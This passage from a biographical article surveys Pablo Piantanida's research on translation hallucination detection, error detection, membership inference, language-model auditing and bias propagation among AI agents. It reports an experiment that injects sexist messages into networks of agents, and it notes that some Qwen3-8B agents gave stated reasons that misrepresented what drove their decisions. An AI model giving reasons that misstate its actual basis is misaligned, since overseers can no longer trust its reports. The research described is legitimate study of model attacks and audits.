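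- **Learning from little data.** Labelled medical images are scarce, partly because specialists have to label them by hand.
- **Leaks from trained software.** The project aimed to measure how much a model reveals about its training data, so that auditors could check the privacy risk.

The intended applications were self-driving cars, medical imaging and privacy audits. The application to self-driving cars follows directly from DOCTOR, and the one to privacy audits from the work on anonymisation. Piantanida returned to both in his later research.

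His work with Fabrice Labeau, an engineer at McGill, concerns the privacy of smart electricity meters. It dates back to the European fellowship, before ILLS existed.

### Honours and service

Most of Piantanida's professional service has been in information theory and security. In 2019, he was a general co-chair of the IEEE International Symposium on Information Theory, the field's main annual conference, while already working on deep learning. His website also lists a past term as associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* and area chair roles at several conferences. He is a Senior Member of IEEE, the international association of electrical engineers.

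His awards are for more recent work on language. InfoLM, which he developed with Pierre Colombo and Chloé Clavel, won an award at the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It scores a machine-written text against a human-written reference by using a language model to turn each into a probability distribution over words, then measuring how far apart the distributions are. COSMIC, which Cheung co-authored, received an area-chair award in 2024 from ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. It rates a system that writes summaries by estimating the mutual information between the original texts and their summaries, which indicates how well someone could make decisions from the summaries alone.

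InfoLM measures how closely a machine-generated text resembles a reference text. COSMIC needs no reference and measures how much information a summary preserves, but a summary that preserves a lot can still be badly written.

### Talks and interviews

Piantanida has explained his subject to non-specialists since at least February 2014, when he spoke about the mathematical nature of information at a science café at École Centrale Paris. In October 2018, during his stay in Montreal, he took part in an event at ÉTS on how AI processes information. More than 450 people attended, including students, engineers and members of the public.

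Since he became director of ILLS, his talks have mostly been about privacy and reliability. He spoke on AI and data privacy at a French symposium with MIT in July 2022, and gave an overview of trustworthy machine learning in May 2023 at a meeting on AI in chemistry at Université Paris-Saclay. In June 2025, the French business news channel BFM Business interviewed him for a feature on Canadian technology at VivaTech, a trade fair in Paris.

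His stated concerns, such as those he raised at the SystemX seminar, are about specific failures of machine-learning models. On his website and in his Mila profile, he takes no position on AI regulation or catastrophic risks from AI.

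## Research on errors, hallucination, privacy and audits (2022–2026)

Much of Piantanida's research since 2022 concerns translations that ignore their source, wrong predictions, models that reveal their training data, and tests that make a system look safer than it is. As in his work on communication, he often treats these failures as a decision between two explanations for what someone observes.

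### Hallucinated translations

Translation software occasionally produces a fluent sentence that has little or nothing to do with the original. These hallucinations are rare, so it is hard to collect enough of them to train a detector. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) presents a detector that needs no examples of them. Guerreiro and Colombo wrote the paper with Piantanida and the University of Lisbon's André Martins, and it appeared at the 2023 ACL conference.

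The detector uses the translation model's attention, the weights with which it draws on each source word as it produces the translation. Averaged over the whole translation, these weights form a probability distribution π over the n source words. In a hallucination, most of the weight often falls on a few irrelevant items, such as the final full stop. The simplest version of the detector measures how far π is from an even spread:

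distance = ½ Σ |πᵢ − 1/n|

This distance is the share of attention that would have to move to make the spread even. If a sentence has five items and the full stop receives 80% of the attention while the others receive 5% each, the distance is 0.6. For weights of 30%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%, it is 0.1.

Good translations do not spread attention evenly either, so a second version compares π with the attention patterns of good translations by the same model, from a pool of 250,000 that an automatic quality measure rated highly. It takes up to 1,000 of similar length, computes the distance to each and averages the four smallest. This distance also depends on how far the attention moves, so shifting 10% of it by four positions counts four times as much as shifting it by one. The idea comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible. A combined detector applies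 the simple version first and uses the second when the simple one finds nothing extreme.

Guerreiro and his co-authors tested the detectors on 3,415 German–English translations that people had checked for hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of translations without hallucinations that each method wrongly flags when it catches 90% of the hallucinations, so lower is better.

| Method | All types | No link to source | Weak link to source | Repeated phrases |
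|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model's own confidence | 59.0 | 4.6 | 65.4 | 73.0 |
| Distance from even attention | 72.2 | 3.3 | 88.3 | 78.8 |
| Distance from good translations | 48.2 | 36.6 | 64.0 | 40.0 |
| Combined detector | 47.6 | 3.6 | 64.6 | 41.4 |
| CometKiwi (separate quality model) | 53.6 | 33.7 | 43.0 | 23.8 |
| LaBSE (separate similarity model) | 26.9 | 0.5 | 28.9 | 50.3 |

The combined detector beats the model's own confidence by about 11 points, mostly because it is better at spotting repetition. But when set to catch 90% of hallucinations, it still flags almost half of the other translations, which is far too many for a filter. A stricter threshold, which only 1% of ordinary translations exceed, is more practical. The detector then still catches most translations that are unrelated to the source, and nearly all the repetitions it misses are mild. LaBSE does much better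 overall, but it is a separate model trained on more than 20 billion sentences, and running it takes extra computation.

The detector also needs the attention weights, which a commercial service that returns only text does not provide. The experiments used fairly small translation models because those had produced the annotated errors. The method does not apply directly to most of today's chatbots, because they have no separate attention from the output to a source text, and many of their answers have no source text.

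### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Piantanida had already used a distance between distributions to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. Igeood, which he presented with Eduardo Dadalto, Florence Alberge and Pierre Duhamel at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, compares a classifier's probabilities p for a new input with the probabilities q that are typical of each class. It uses the Fisher–Rao distance:

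d(p,q) = 2 arccos Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

With two classes, a change from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as a change from 50% to 51%. This makes sense because the first change halves the remaining doubt. A classifier can give ordinary-looking probabilities for a very strange input, so Igeood can also compare the network's internal features when they are available.

REL-U, from ICLR 2024, returns to the problem of DOCTOR, the 2021 method for deciding when to reject a classifier's prediction. Dadalto, Marco Romanelli, Georg Pichler and Piantanida wanted a measure that takes account of which classes a particular classifier tends to confuse. They defined the uncertainty of a prediction as

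s = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the weight for the pair of classes i and j, and dᵢᵢ = 0. If every pair of different classes has a weight of 1, the sum contains every product pᵢpⱼ except the squares. All the products together add up to (Σ pᵢ)² = 1, so

s = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

This is 1 − g in DOCTOR's notation, and it ranks predictions in the same order as DOCTOR's score.

REL-U instead learns the weights from labelled examples, some of which the classifier got wrong. It makes the average of s high for errors and low for correct predictions. The best weight for a pair is proportional to

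λ · (average of pᵢpⱼ among errors) − (1 − λ) · (average of pᵢpⱼ among correct predictions)

or zero if this is negative, where λ sets the relative importance of errors.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats, dogs and lorries apart. The product of the cat and dog probabilities averages 0.10 among errors and 0.02 among correct predictions. For cat and lorry, the averages are 0.030 and 0.014. With λ = ½, the weight for cat and dog is five times the weight for cat and lorry, say 1 and 0.2. DOCTOR would give the same score to a prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog as to one of 60% cat and 40% lorry, but with these weights the first has an uncertainty of 0.48 and the second 0.096.

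In tests on image classifiers, REL-U mostly matched or beat earlier detectors, including DOCTOR. However, it needs labelled errors, and good classifiers make few of them. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 50 errors on 1,000 labelled images, but 100 classes form 4,950 pairs, so there would be little data for estimating many of the weights. REL-U also cannot detect an error when the classifier assigns 100% probability to the wrong class, because s is then zero regardless of the weights. At another conference in 2024, Piantanida and colleagues extended error detection to models that predict numbers.

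### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference means determining whether a person's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a certain disease, this reveals that the person has the disease. Researchers usually test a model's privacy by trying known attacks, but a better attack may exist. In *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2023), Eric Aubinais, Elisabeth Gassiat and Piantanida asked how well the best possible attack could do. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Aubinais and Gassiat worked at the Orsay mathematics laboratory, where Piantanida had been a visitor.

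In their set-up, the attacker knows the trained model θ and how its owner trained it. The attacker then receives a record z and has to say whether it comes from the training data. If half of the records do and both kinds of mistake count equally, the security of the training method is

Sec = 2 · (1 − accuracy of the best attack)

It is 1 if no attack beats a coin toss and 0 if some attack is always right. The general definition allows other proportions and weights. The main theorem is that

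Sec = 1 − Δ

where Δ measures how different the pair (θ, z) looks when z is a training record and when it is new. More exactly, it is the largest gap in probability between the two cases that any yes-or-no test of the pair can produce. A new record is independent of the model, while a training record has influenced it. The attacker therefore faces a problem Piantanida knew from distributed hypothesis testing, which is to tell a related pair from an unrelated one.

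If the model and a single training record share I bits of mutual information, Δ is at most about √(0.35 · I). For I = 0.01 bit, Δ is below 0.06 and no attack is right more than 53% of the time. Aubinais and his co-authors warn that this limit is often far too pessimistic.

Overfitting, in which a model matches its training data too closely, leaves that data exposed. In one experiment, after a neural network had trained for 2,500 steps on values of a sine function, its loss was below one in a million on every training record but on almost no unseen record. An attacker who checked for a loss that small could almost always tell whether a record was in the training data, although choosing the threshold is hard without knowing how long the network trained. For ordinary linear regression on noisy data, security is exactly zero when there are more parameters than records, and it approaches 1 as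 the number of records grows.

Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida also found a guarantee that holds for any training method, provided that records can take only certain values. If value k has probability pₖ and there are n training records, then

Sec ≥ 1 − C / (2√n), where C = Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

C measures how diverse the data are. The guarantee holds even if the "model" is a complete copy of the data, because common values appear in the copy whether or not a given person took part. With 100 equally likely values, C is about 10, and a security of 95% takes about 10,000 records. With a million values, it takes about 100 million, which is again roughly 100 records per value. Detailed medical records are nearly unique, so a hospital would have to make them much coarser to benefit, for example by recording ages in decades.

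Security in this sense is also an average, so it can hide the exposure of individual records. If one record in 100 is fully exposed and the rest are perfectly safe, Δ is 0.01 and security is 99%. This matters because models tend to memorise unusual records. Differential privacy, the standard defence, adds noise to limit each record's influence on the model. It protects every record, but strong protection often makes the model less accurate.

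Since security is very hard to compute for real models, Aubinais, Philippe Formont, Piantanida and Gassiat then studied quantized models, which store their parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Rounding a finished model cannot help the best attacker, who could have rounded the original, but some rounding methods hide more information than others. According to the abstract on Mila's website, they derived an indicator that ranks these methods by security and tested it on synthetic and drug-discovery data. The underlying theory is asymptotic (it describes what happens as the amount of data grows), so the indicator is better suited to comparing methods than to certifying a particular model.

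### What an audit should add to a test

In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Jakob Mökander and colleagues defined an audit as a systematic, independent process of gathering and assessing evidence about an entity and reporting the results to those concerned. Piantanida's clearest recent statement on AI oversight is *Auditing Is Not Evaluating*, a 2026 position paper about what this evidence should look like. He and his co-authors argue that standard tests of language models can mislead auditors. For example, a model may look robust on a fixed list of prompts but fail when people adapt their questions to its answers.

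They call for evidence that is dynamic, contextual, budget-aware and reliable. An auditor of a hospital's chatbot, for instance, would follow up on its answers and test it on the kinds of patients and rules it will meet there. The auditor would also spend a limited number of questions where they are likely to reveal the most, and collect enough evidence for others to trust the result. The proposed framework has four components:

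- the auditing scope, which sets what the audit covers
- the interactor, which carries out the exchanges with the model
- the evaluator, which judges the responses
- the output, which is what the auditor reports

There is good evidence that fixed tests can mislead. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* reports that scores on two well-known tests, MMLU (knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), fall sharply when researchers reorder the answers, reword the questions or add distracting details. An auditor can prepare such variations in advance, so this finding supports varied questions more than adaptive ones.

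Piantanida's work on "unlearning" with Zahra Dehghani, Mohammadhadi Shateri and others is better evidence for active probing. Engineers sometimes alter a classifier so that it no longer recognises a class, and the class then appears to be gone in an ordinary accuracy test. The team showed that an auditor can sometimes recover the class without any of the original data, by generating artificial internal representations and adjusting only the final layer. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

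Cost is a serious obstacle to adaptive audits. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, an auditor needs about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At ten exchanges each, that is 3,000 responses to assess for one kind of failure in one version of the model. Chauvin and colleagues (2026), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that existing audit methods cost too much to run regularly on the many models available online. They instead request a single token (a word or part of a word) repeatedly and check whether its probability has changed. This costs about a thousandth as much and can detect a single step of further training. An auditor can use it to decide when to test a model again, though it cannot show whether the new version is safe.

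Adaptive audits are also hard to repeat. A small random difference in an early answer can change every later question, and two models in the same audit may face quite different questions. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* also points out that models that companies run online can change even when the prompts and test code stay the same. Auditors can reduce the problem by fixing the rules for choosing questions, the scoring guide and the number of repeat runs, and by reporting how much the results vary.

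Even then, if an auditor hunts for failures and finds ten in 100 conversations, ordinary users may encounter them at a different rate. Estimating that rate takes a representative sample of conversations, which the auditor can choose in advance. Adaptive questions are better for finding failures, and fixed ones for measuring how common they are and comparing models. The call for budget-aware and reliable evidence reflects these difficulties, but it conflicts with the call for dynamic evidence, since each follow-up question adds to the cost and makes the audit harder to repeat.

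### Biased messages among AI agents

Audits become even harder when several AI agents work together, because each agent may pass a test alone while the group makes unfair decisions. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) studies how a biased message spreads through such a group. Clea Chataigner, who is affiliated with ILLS, and Mina Arzaghi wrote it with Florian Carichon, Piantanida and Golnoosh Farnadi.

Each group had five agents, all running the same language model, in one of five networks:

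| Network | Who reads whose answers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Everyone reads everyone else's | Majority vote |
| Mesh | Each agent reads those of three others | Majority vote |
| Star | A central agent exchanges answers with the other four | Central agent |
| Chain | Each agent reads only the previous one's | Last agent |
| Cycle | As in the chain, but the last answer returns to the first agent | First agent |

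The agents had to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether a diabetes patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For each task, Chataigner and her co-authors used 1,000 records, balanced by gender and outcome. They replaced one or more agents' answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, along with an openly sexist reason. They compared the later decisions with those of the same network without the false answers.

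Chains and cycles were the most vulnerable. One measure of unfairness was the gap between men and women in how often the group correctly answered "true". With Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most, a single biased answer changed this gap by up to 70 percentage points in a chain and 61 in a cycle. The largest change in a fully connected network was 25 points, which required four of the five agents to be biased. In the star, a biased answer from the centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, while biased answers from one to three outer agents hardly affected the centre's final decision.

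Other models reacted differently. In the chain, one biased answer reversed up to 20% of Gemma-4-12B's final decisions, but its fairness score changed little because the reversals went in both directions and largely cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at that score would have missed them. Gemma-4-26B-A4B tended to move away from the bias in chains and cycles. Some agents running Qwen3-8B explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but reversed their decision anyway, for instance by dismissing a woman's education as insufficient evidence of a high income. Their stated reasons were therefore unreliable evidence of whether the bias had influenced them.

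The networks also differed in how the agents reached decisions. In the fully connected and mesh networks, all five agents made a first decision before reading anyone else's, and a majority vote decided the outcome. In a chain, every agent after the first read another's answer before deciding, and the last agent alone decided the outcome. Independent first decisions and voting may therefore explain part of the protection that Chataigner and her co-authors found in the denser networks. They used small groups of identical agents and blatant bias, and they acknowledge that subtler messages might spread differently.
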